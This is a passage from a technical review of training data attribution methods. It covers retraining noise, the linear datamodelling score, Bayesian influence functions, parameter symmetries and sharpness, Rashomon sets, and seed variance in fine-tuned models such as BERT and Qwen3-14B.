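The theorem assumes that the loss has a global minimum, that its first three derivatives are bounded, that its nonzero curvatures at the global minima are bounded away from zero, and that ℓₖ has the same value at all of them. The last assumption excludes cases like the two-well loss. Without its tilt, both wells are global minima with equal probability. Adding even a tiny tilt moves nearly all the probability to the left well at a low enough temperature, and no small shift can reproduce that change. The theorem also requires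 a global minimum, which Theorem 2 does not, so little can be concluded from it about real training runs unless their final parameters are distributed roughly as it assumes.

### Noise in leave-one-out retraining

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is valid but noisy. Deleting one example shifts the distribution of trained models only slightly, while changing the seed can change the result a lot. This noise could also explain the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found.

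Suppose the loss on a test example varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting a certain training example raises the mean loss by 0.002. If we train once with the training example and once without it, using different seeds, the difference in loss has a standard deviation of about 0.071 and has the right sign only 51% of the time. To reduce the standard error of the mean difference to 0.001, half the size of the effect, we would need 5,000 runs with the training example and 5,000 without it.

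Suppose we test an attribution method on many single deletions, whose true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.002. Even if the method predicts every effect perfectly, the number of runs we average limits its correlation with the retraining results.

| Runs averaged for each deletion | Correlation of perfect predictions with the results |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
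| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 |

With one run per deletion, a useless method would also score about zero, so the test needs more runs to distinguish it from a good one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested unrolled differentiation this way, using it to predict the effects of deletions from the concrete data on a network with three hidden layers. With single runs, the correlation was close to zero. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between the predicted and actual means approached 90%, even though the original and retrained models had independent seeds.

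That is good evidence that noise alone can make a working method appear to fail. It does not show that noise explains the failures on larger networks, where averaging over hundreds of seeds for each deletion would take a great deal of compute. Averaging also cannot remove a systematic error, such as the missing movement between wells.

Reducing the noise takes fewer runs if each run with the training example is paired with a run without it that uses the same seed. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.99, the 5,000 runs on each side in the worked example drop to 50. Pairing helps explain the high correlations that *MAGIC* reports. If small differences grow quickly during training, though, the paired runs soon have little in common and the advantage disappears.

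### The linear datamodelling score

Deleting many examples at once also raises the signal. In the example above, deleting 100 random examples has only about 10 times the effect of deleting one, because the effects of helpful and harmful examples partly cancel. With one run per deletion, a perfect method then has a correlation of 0.37, the same as with 100 runs for each single-example deletion.

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) uses this idea and is now a common test of attribution methods. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and retrains on each. The method predicts each result by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. For one test example, the LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results across the subsets, and the tester then averages over test examples. (The formula printed in *Bayesian Influence Functions for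 Hessian-Free Data Attribution* ranks the test examples within each retrained model instead, so its values may not be comparable with others.)

Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the usual LDS evaluates only influence on the mean, so it doesn't test whether a method predicts changes in the spread. Because it uses only ranks, it also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. They recommend a version based on the Wasserstein distance, which is sensitive to both.

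Noise remains a problem even with large subsets. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the result of retraining on subset S with random choices ξ as

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + noise,

where F(S) is the average over all possible runs. Testers usually measure every test example on the same retrained models, so their noise is correlated. If an unlucky run has a high loss on one picture of a cat, it may well have a high loss on the others, and averaging over a thousand cats would not remove that error. More training runs would.

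The attribution scores are noisy too, since they depend on which trained model the method examines. Researchers often average them over several independently trained models. Averaging over E models shrinks the random part of the score by a factor of √E. However, the average estimates how the data affect a typical run, and the model somebody wants to explain may not be typical.

### How much the scores depend on the seed

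*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the true effect of leaving out an example varies with the initial parameters and the composition of the batches, and recommended checking this variance before trusting an attribution score. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST with two data orders that differed only in which of two images came first. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all gave one of these images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

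Evidence on how much this affects the LDS is mixed. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, reports small error bars over five seeds for a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR-10, except for methods that scored close to zero. But its error bars show the standard error of the mean, so the spread between individual seeds is about 2.2 times as wide. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* repeated its whole CIFAR-10 experiment with five seeds and found that the LDS varied substantially. Several methods had similar scores within each seed, so they seem to have predicted well or badly on the same seeds, which points to noise in the retrained models or a weakness the methods share.

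Panda and colleagues propose to include the noise in the definition of influence. Suppose someone deletes an example with probability one half, trains, and shows us only a measurement of the result. The example is influential if we can tell whether it was deleted. They quantify influence by finding the μ for which this task is as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. For normal distributions, μ is the signal-to-noise ratio. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time detects the deletion 26% of the time if μ is 1, and 91% of the time if μ is 3.

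The mean effect of deleting a training example is not enough to decide which example to delete. In their illustration, deleting one example raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing, so the mean effect is the same. A developer who can train only one model should delete the first example, because its effect is reliable. A developer who plans to train 20 models and keep the best should delete the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one run gains the full point.

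A single μ cannot express this difference either. In response, Panda and colleagues adapt a theorem from data privacy theory to show that the comparison approaches the normal case when training consists of many nearly identical steps. This result probably does not describe final models that fall into separate groups, as in the two-well example.

Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of runs, so the f-INE method uses one. At many points during the run, it compares the test example's gradient with the average gradients of two batches, one that contains the training example and one that does not. It then measures how distinguishable the two sets of comparisons are. This substitutes variation over time within one run for variation between runs, so a run that stays in the left well gives no information about what happens in the right one.

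Panda and colleagues tested f-INE by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B on a set of instructions to which they had added 50 examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden, then looking for those examples by their influence. The top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of them, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. The f-INE scores also varied less across three seeds. The standard deviation of an example's score, divided by the absolute value of its mean, was on average 64% lower than with LESS. Recovering the planted examples is stronger evidence than low variation, because a method that gives every example the same score has no variation either. Neither result tests whether μ predicts what retraining would do. On mislabelled MNIST images, f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn.

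### Explaining a single released model

People who use a language model use one draw from μ_D, and they may not care about the others. Suppose that one document in the training data makes the model reveal passwords with 2% of seeds, and that without the document it never does. The document's influence on the mean is only 0.02, but if the released model is one of the 2%, it reveals passwords only because of that document. An average can also describe a model that no run produces. In the two-well example, the mean of θ is −0.113, and no run ends near that value.

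This objection is right for someone who has to find out why a particular model misbehaved. That person should fix the seed, as *MAGIC* does, or study that model's parameters. But a developer deciding whether to keep the document for the next training run needs the 2% figure, because that run will use a new seed. Anyone who wants to know whether a dataset produces a behaviour reliably or only by luck needs the same kind of figure.

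For large models, the difficulty is more practical than conceptual. A developer who pretrains a large language model once has a single draw and cannot tell from it how much other draws would differ. Varying the seed only in fine-tuning takes far less compute than repeating pretraining, but it shows only what the fine-tuning data tend to do to that pretrained model.

### Bayesian influence functions

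Statisticians have another way to get a distribution over parameters. In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a prior φ(θ), which says how plausible each setting of the parameters is before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability that the parameters give to the data. When the loss is a negative log-probability, as cross-entropy is, and example i has weight wᵢ (normally 1), the result is the posterior

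p(θ) ∝ φ(θ) exp(−Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ)).

The Bayesian influence of example k on a measurement m is the rate at which the posterior mean of m changes with wₖ. Differentiating that mean, including the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives

−E[mℓₖ] + E[m]E[ℓₖ] = −Cov(ℓₖ, m).

The formula contains no Hessian, so flat directions cause no problems. If parameters with low loss on example k also tend to have low loss on the test example, the covariance is positive, and giving k more weight lowers the expected test loss.

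Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two wells. The losses on example k and on the test example are 1 and 2 in the left well, and 3 and 4 in the right well. Their covariance is 1, so raising the weight of k by a small ε lowers the expected test loss by about ε. The entire decrease comes from the left well becoming more probable, which adding an offset to each model does not capture.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, split the covariance into an average within the wells and a part between them. With probabilities π and 1 − π for the wells, the part between them is

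π(1 − π) × (difference in mean loss on k) × (difference in mean test loss).

In the example this is 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1. It is largest when the probability is evenly split, so Lee and colleagues expect influence to peak, and possibly change sign, while a network moves from one kind of solution to another. They tested this on a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The training example "dog" improved performance on "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but harmed performance on "sparrow" later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Leave-one-out retraining showed a similar pattern.

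### The local version and its retraining results

Sampling the full posterior of a large network is infeasible, so *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* samples near one trained model θˢ. It replaces the prior with a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² added to the total loss. The sampler starts at θˢ, takes noisy gradient steps, and records the losses on all the training and test examples as it goes. The covariances of those losses are the influence scores.

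If the local posterior is approximately normal and θˢ is a local minimum, the leading term of the score is

−∇m · (nH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ.

This is the damped influence function with λ = γ/n. The higher-order terms describe aspects of the loss's shape that the Hessian does not, but it is unclear how much they contribute in practice.

The sampler has a second setting, an inverse temperature β that multiplies the total loss. In the normal approximation, the effective damping becomes γ/(βn). The settings for the paper's retraining tests give rough values of 50 for an image classifier and 62.5 for a language model. Damping of that size would make all directions with a curvature well below 50 count about equally, as in the gradient product. The choice of γ and β therefore matters a great deal, and there is no rigorous theory for making it. The paper describes both as part of the definition of the local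 posterior, so two researchers with different settings are estimating different quantities, even if both sample perfectly.

For the image test, the researchers retrained a ResNet-9 a hundred times on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The local Bayesian scores had about the same LDS as EK-FAC, slightly higher with little data and slightly lower with more, and both did better than TRAK and the gradient product. The researchers ran TRAK with only one model, although it is designed to average over several. Oddly, the scores came from a model trained for eight epochs, while the retrained models were trained for only one.

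The results were worse for a language model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Even after a wide search over settings, the local Bayesian scores reached an LDS of only 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the gradient product. The researchers attribute the gap to the sampler and expect better samplers to close it. On the largest language models they timed, their method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but they did not retrain those models to test its accuracy.

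### Whether a posterior describes what training produces

A posterior depends on the loss, the prior and the temperature. The distribution over seeds also depends on the starting points, the step size, the batch size and when training stops. In the two-well example, a Boltzmann distribution with β = 10 puts about 99.7% of its probability in the left well, while gradient descent from a random start ends there in 53.75% of runs. A different β would give a different percentage, but we would have to know the result of training to choose it. Di Carlo and colleagues found that batch noise pulls networks away from points of lower loss, which is a reason to expect such differences in real networks.

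Researchers in this area acknowledge the gap between Bayesian inference and ordinary training. Lee and colleagues model the optimiser as an idealised Bayesian learner, then test the predictions on ordinary training. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* bases its expectation of a good linear datamodelling score (LDS) on the hypothesis that retraining with SGD approximates Bayesian inference. It also presents its method as a case of distributional attribution for changes in the mean.

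That description fits the local version only loosely. The penalty keeps the samples close to θˢ, so the distribution contains slight variations of one trained model, not the models other seeds would have produced. If θˢ is in the left well and γ is large, the covariance between wells is zero. The local score is closer to the PBRF than to influence on μ_D, because the local score and the PBRF both describe how the trained parameters respond under a penalty for moving away from them.

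## Different parameters that compute the same function

Some of the weight differences between training runs with different seeds have no effect on behaviour, because a symmetry can change nearly every weight while leaving every output the same.

### Reordering, rescaling and refactoring

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x),

where wᵢ contains the weights into unit i, aᵢ is the weight out of it, and σ is the activation function. Swapping two units along with their weights only reorders the sum. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained a small language model with 2,048 such units in each layer. Each layer therefore has 2,048! equivalent orderings, a number with 5,895 digits.

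If σ is the ReLU function max(0, z), we can also multiply wᵢ by any positive number c and divide aᵢ by c without changing the network's output, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) applied 200 random rescalings of this kind to a trained network. The outputs changed by about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

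Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) has a larger family of symmetries. It adds a correction BA to a weight matrix, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA.

With r = 8, G has 64 free entries, so every adapted matrix has a 64-dimensional family of equivalent factors. The query and key matrices in a transformer's attention layers have the same kind of freedom, because they affect the attention scores only through their product.

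The effect of a single component of a LoRA correction, such as the third column of B with the third row of A, depends on G, which can mix the components without changing BA. Suppose A and B are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Deleting the first component changes BA by a matrix of size 1, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If G has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), BA is still the identity, but deleting the first component now changes it by a matrix of size 10.05. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable G can give this change any size from the smallest singular value of BA upwards.

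### Why a global minimum is rarely unique

Applying a symmetry to a global minimum gives another global minimum, since the loss depends only on the outputs. The minimum can therefore be unique only if every symmetry leaves it unchanged. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the parameters unless every weight it multiplies or divides is zero, so a unique minimum would need a hidden layer that does nothing. For LoRA, A and B would both have to be zero, so fine-tuning would leave the model unchanged. Even if reordering were the only symmetry, the minimum could be unique only if all the hidden units within each layer were identical.

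Weight decay removes some of this freedom by penalising lopsided scales, but the penalty is the same for every ordering and for every rotation of the LoRA factors.

Rescaling and refactoring are continuous, so they trace curves of constant loss. At a stationary point on such a curve, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. But these symmetries explain only a small part of the flatness in real networks. A ReLU layer with 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 512 outputs has about 2.1 million weights but only 2,048 rescaling directions. Arjevani found structure in the Hessian even where the learned weights had only trivial symmetry, and traced most of it to a nearby, more symmetric configuration.

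### The model f(x) = abx

Two parameters are enough to show what a symmetry does to an explanation. Let f(x) = abx, and suppose that every training input is 1 and the targets average 1. With squared error, the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

plus a constant. The points (1, 1) and (2, ½) both compute f(x) = x and are both global minima.

The gradient of the product ab is (b, a), with squared length s = a² + b². At a minimum, s is the Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue. For a training example k with a residual (prediction minus target) of 1, the pseudoinverse influence function gives an effect of s/s = 1 on the prediction for x = 1, before dividing by the number of examples. With damping λ, the effect is s/(s + λ). The dot product of the two gradients is s.

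| Quantity | At (1, 1) | At (2, ½) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction for x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared length of the weights | 2 | 4.25 |
| Largest curvature | 2 | 4.25 |
| Gradient product | 2 | 4.25 |
| Influence, pseudoinverse | 1 | 1 |
| Influence, damping of 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

With 100 training examples, deleting example k would actually raise the prediction by 0.0101 at both points. The pseudoinverse gives 0.0100 at both, while the damped formula gives 0.0067 at (1, 1) and 0.0081 at (2, ½). The damped values differ because damping penalises the distance the parameters move, and a given change in ab takes a shorter move from (2, ½) than from (1, 1).

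The choice of coordinates can also change the ranking of training examples. Let f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with half the training inputs at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). Example A has input (1, 0) and a residual of 1, and example B has input (0, 1) and a residual of 1.2. When all four weights are 1, the gradient products for the prediction at (1, 1) are 2 for A and 2.4 for B. Changing (a₁, b₁) to (2, ½) leaves the function the same but raises A's gradient product to 4.25, while B's stays at 2.4, so A now ranks first. Influence computed with a damping of 1 also reverses the ranking, but influence computed with the pseudoinverse still ranks B first.

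A quantity that changes under a symmetry describes the coordinates as well as the model. The PBRF and local Bayesian influence are both such quantities, because they penalise ordinary distance from the trained parameters. The size of the effect depends on the damping, λ. In the two-parameter model, damping of 0.01 gives 0.995 and 0.998, which are close enough for most purposes. Damping of 50, roughly the effective value in the local Bayesian experiment on images, gives 0.038 and 0.078. Even a small λ can have this effect in near-flat directions.

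*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the standard TRAK code adds damping to the curvature of the summed loss instead of the average loss, so equivalent damping values under the two conventions differ by a factor of the dataset size.

Bayesian methods have a related problem. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) studies a common approximation that places a normal distribution around the trained weights. Its samples spread widely in a straight line along each flat direction, but the weights related by a symmetry usually lie on a curve that bends away from that line. At (1, 1), the flat direction is (1, −1), and moving along it to (1 + t, 1 − t) changes the product of the weights to 1 − t². At t = 1, the network outputs zero. Roy and colleagues argue that this mismatch is why such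 samples often fit even the training data badly.

### When influence does not depend on the coordinates

The pseudoinverse gave the same answer at both points because the example met two conditions. Suppose a symmetry takes θ to θ′, and let J be its matrix of first derivatives. By the chain rule,

∇m(θ) = Jᵀ∇m(θ′) and H(θ) = JᵀH(θ′)J.

The second equation holds at a stationary point. Elsewhere it has an extra term containing the gradient of the loss. This term vanishes if the symmetry is linear, and reordering, rescaling by a fixed c and refactoring by a fixed G are all linear.

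To compute influence, we solve Hu = ∇ℓₖ for u and take ∇m·u. If u solves the equation at θ, then Ju solves it at θ′. Since ∇m(θ′)·Ju equals ∇m(θ)·u, the influence is the same at θ and θ′.

If the Hessian H has flat directions, a solution exists only if ∇ℓₖ is in the range of H, meaning that it has no component along them. The solutions then differ by vectors v with Hv = 0, and they all give the same influence only if ∇m is also in the range of H. Undamped influence is therefore invariant at a stationary point if both gradients are in the range of H.

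Symmetries alone do not violate the range condition. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient of the loss has no component along a continuous symmetry, because the loss is constant along it. The same proof applies to the gradient of any measurement of the network's outputs. But a network may also have flat directions that change its prediction on a test input without changing the training loss to second order. The range condition then fails, and the pseudoinverse gives an answer that depends on the choice of coordinates.

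The Gauss-Newton matrix follows the transformation rule even away from stationary points, because it contains only first derivatives of the network. An undamped version could therefore, in principle, be invariant for models whose training stopped early. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) note in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that researchers mostly use the pseudoinverse in theory and damping in practice, because damping is numerically stable.

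### Single weights, norms and distances

The size of a single weight in a ReLU network is hard to interpret, since rescaling can make any nonzero weight arbitrarily large or small without changing the network's output. Comparing the weights into the same unit is safer, because rescaling the unit multiplies them all by the same number. Rescaling the unit also preserves the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. The weight for "child" in the hospital's logistic regression does not have this problem, because changing it changes the model's predictions.

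Weight norms are no better at measuring a function's complexity. In the two-parameter model, the parameters (100, 0.01) compute the same function as (1, 1), but their squared norm is 5,000 times as large.

The distance between two runs' parameters doesn't reliably show how differently their models behave. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 2.83 apart and compute the same function. The points (1000, 0.001) and (1000, 0.002) are only 0.001 apart, but the second produces twice the output of the first.

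### The dispute over sharpness

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely change the loss, so the solution does not depend on very precise weights and is less likely to have fit chance patterns in the data. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) describes later evidence that training with large batches leads to sharper minima, which generalise worse.

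Dinh et al. (2017) used rescaling to argue against this explanation in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by α and dividing the second by α leaves the function unchanged, but divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp. In the two-parameter model, (10, 0.1) has a curvature of 100.01 instead of 2.

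Other definitions of sharpness also fail. One measures the largest increase in loss within a small distance ε. If we shrink the first layer to length ε, that neighbourhood includes a network whose first layer is zero, which gives the same output for every input. Another measures the volume of the connected region where the loss is nearly constant, but rescaling makes that volume infinite, so every minimum is infinitely flat by this definition. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar counterexample for a definition that measures the largest increase only within a random subspace.

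This proves that sharpness in ordinary coordinates cannot by itself determine how well a function generalises. But it doesn't show that training ever reaches the very sharp copies. Training also depends on the coordinates, so sharpness might still predict generalisation among the networks that training produces.

The two-parameter model shows how much training can depend on which of several equivalent parameter settings it starts from. The starting points (1, 0) and (3, 0) both compute f(x) = 0. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − b² almost constant, so the runs end near (1.27, 0.79) and (3.02, 0.33). Both networks then compute f(x) = x, but the curvature of the loss is 2.24 at the first endpoint and 9.22 at the second.

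Larger steps change where the second run ends. With a step size of 0.25, the curvature of 9.22 is above the stability limit of 8. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so the weights become closer in magnitude as the run from (3, 0) overshoots back and forth. It ends near (2.34, 0.43), where the curvature is 5.65. Sharpness therefore depends on the starting scale and the step size, even when the function is the same.

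LoRA training also depends on which factors B and A represent the product BA. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) reports that most existing optimisers update BA differently when they start from different factors with the same product, and proposes one that does not. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) checked this optimiser from two equivalent starts and found agreement to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) suggests saving effort by removing the part of each update that lies along the symmetry. This can't help plain gradient descent, because the gradient has no such part, but Adam's rescaled updates may have one.

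Whether sharpness predicts generalisation is still an open empirical question, and some studies report that it does so poorly in transformers. *Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) attributes this to sharpness measures that ignore the symmetries of attention, and defines one that treats equivalent parameters as a single point. That answers Dinh and colleagues' objection, but an invariant measure can still be a bad predictor. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds that, on synthetic tasks, both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly.

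### Invariant measures and fixed scales

The simplest remedy is to measure something that the symmetry cannot change, which for LoRA means studying the product BA instead of its factors. *W2T* (2026) splits BA into components by singular value decomposition, which gives the same result for every choice of G. This determines the third component as long as the singular values differ. If two are equal, as in the identity example, any rotation of their components is equally valid.

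It is harder to make curvature agree between parameters that compute the same function. Kristiadi and colleagues multiply the Hessian H by the inverse of a metric, a matrix M that defines lengths in parameter space. If M changes correctly with the coordinates, the eigenvalues of M⁻¹H stay the same. They study changes of coordinates, such as replacing a variance with its logarithm, and leave symmetries for future work. For the two points related by a symmetry, using ordinary distance at both still gives curvatures of 2 and 4.25.

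Measuring relative changes in the weights would handle rescaling. In the two-parameter model, M then has 1/a² and 1/b² on its diagonal, and the curvature is 2 at both points. If the damping penalty also uses relative changes, influence with λ = 1 is 0.67 at both. But relative changes are undefined for a weight of zero, and this M does not handle the mixing of LoRA components. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) handles mixing by projecting onto the spaces spanned by the factors, which are the same for every G.

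Alternatively, we can agree on one scale before measuring anything. Terin rescales each ReLU unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, which turns (2, ½) into (1, 1). Doing this after training changes the parameters but not the function they compute. It makes damped influence reproducible, but the value 0.67 is then partly a result of the convention. Fixing the scale is not enough for LoRA, because balanced factors can still rotate without changing their product.

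Terin also trained a regression network with 20 hidden units using a penalty that encourages balance. The penalty kept training stable at a learning rate of 0.02, where ordinary training became unstable. A weak penalty hardly changed the validation error (0.5156 instead of 0.5169, well within the variation between seeds), while a strong one raised it to 0.63. Balancing the network this way can change the function that training finds, so it is no longer just a convention.

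### Matching units across networks

To compare two runs, we also have to know which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in the other. Suppose one network computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and another has the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging their weights gives two units with incoming weights of zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero. If we first swap the units in one network, the averaged network also computes |x|.

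Theus and colleagues use this kind of averaging as a test. They move in a straight line between two sets of parameters and compare the loss at each point with the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the ends. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds that average. They credit Git Re-Basin, a 2022 method that reorders units to match their weights, with removing the barrier between modified ResNets.

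Reordering was not enough for transformers. Their residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, can also be rotated without changing the function if the weights are rotated to match. Theus and colleagues matched units and attention heads while also fitting a rotation. They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and small GPT-2-style models on text from books. The table gives the barriers before and after matching.

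| Matching method | Image classifiers | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| By activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| By weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Much of the apparent distance between these runs therefore came from the choice of coordinates. The learned method chooses its transformations to lower the loss between the two networks, so the low barrier is partly a result of that optimization, although the barrier was measured on test data. The matches between units hardly changed during learning, but this is weak evidence that they are correct, because learning started from the matches found by comparing weights.

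Two networks can compute different functions even when the barrier between them is zero. For example, two linear regressions trained with squared error never have a barrier between them, however different their predictions are, because their loss is convex. Matching makes it reasonable to compare weights across networks, but only comparing their outputs can show whether the networks behave alike.

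## Different functions that fit the data equally well

Two networks can have the same loss even if no symmetry relates them. They then compute different functions, so their outputs differ on some inputs, and the loss gives no reason to prefer either network.

Suppose each example has two features, x₁ and x₂, each either −1 or 1, and the target is x₁. The features agree on 99.5% of examples. A linear model with weight 1 − d on x₁ and d on x₂ is right when the features agree and off by 2d when they don't, so its loss, the average squared error, is 0.005 × (2d)² = 0.02d². The loss is 0 at d = 0, where the model uses only x₁, and rises to 0.02 at d = 1, where the model uses only x₂ and gives the wrong answer whenever the features disagree.

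If the features agree on every training example, every value of d gives zero training loss, and the initial weights determine which one gradient descent reaches. It ends at (0.5, 0.5) when it starts from (0, 0), and at (0.9, 0.1) when it starts from (0.6, −0.2). Moving along this flat direction changes the prediction for any input where the features disagree, so the direction is not a symmetry.

### Rashomon sets and underspecification

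A Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one. For a class of models F, a loss L on held-out data and a tolerance ε, it is

R_ε = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε},

where L* is the lowest loss in F. (The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.) The members are functions, so reordering a network's hidden units adds nothing to the set.

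D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study underspecification, a related property of the whole training pipeline, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out performance. A Rashomon set also includes good models that training never finds, so a pipeline that always returned d = 0 would not be underspecified, even if the Rashomon set were large.

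D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the model with the best test score has to rely on the wrong thing. One image classifier for skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected some of the doctors' judgment, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse, and retraining would have reproduced the defect. If a pipeline is underspecified, some runs may produce a model without the defect, but their held-out scores don't distinguish them from the others. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with different seeds and tested them under conditions that the ordinary test set does not cover. The results varied between seeds in image classification, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

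### Tolerance, test data and model class

In the two-feature example, a tolerance of 0.0002 admits values of d between −0.1 and 0.1, so every admitted model relies mainly on x₁. A tolerance of 0.02 admits values between −1 and 1, including the model that ignores x₁. If the features disagree on half of the test examples, the loss becomes 2d², and a tolerance of 0.02 admits only values between −0.1 and 0.1. Which models are admitted also depends on the model class. If the class contains only the two models that use a single feature, a tolerance of 0.0002 in the original example admits just one of them.

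The same tolerance can admit very different shares of models depending on their type. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's actions from a description of the surrounding traffic, and kept those with at least 95% of the best model's performance. All 100 gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees, met this standard, but only 32 of the 116 graph neural networks did.

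Equally good models can also score differently on a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would be only 0.21 points on unlimited data of the same kind. A tolerance of half a point would therefore exclude many runs mostly because of which examples happened to be in the test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in quality.

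### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration is by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples.

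On the ordinary MNLI test, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which is designed to expose shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model using this shortcut would judge that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, where guessing would score 50%.

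| Construction | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A tolerance of 1.2 points includes all 100 models when they are evaluated on MNLI, but it would exclude most of them on the swapped sentences.

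The passives are a different problem because every run failed on them. Nothing about MNLI seems to require this failure, so the Rashomon set probably contains models that handle passives well, but none of the 100 fine-tuning runs from these pretrained weights produced one.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima. Their runs lasted only three epochs, and they did not show that any had reached a minimum. But *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. That work found that the models relying on word overlap and the models using syntax lie in separate basins of the loss, which supports the weaker claim that the runs ended in different regions.

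The models also disagreed on individual MNLI examples. Any two gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, but on 28% of the examples some models were right and others wrong. Disagreement between equally accurate models is called predictive multiplicity. A common measure is ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two models disagree, which cannot fall as more models are added. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a lender whose model denies a loan that an equally accurate model would approve, which gives the applicant a fair reason to ask why the lender chose that model.

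### Seeds in large language models

Few researchers have repeated this kind of experiment on large models because fine-tuning them many times takes a lot of compute, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) used three seeds to fine-tune Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation across seeds at two points in training.

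| Test | After 80 steps | After 160 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 93.4 ± 0.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 58.2 ± 2.3 | 61.7 ± 1.6 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 81.4 ± 2.4 | 88.6 ± 0.6 |
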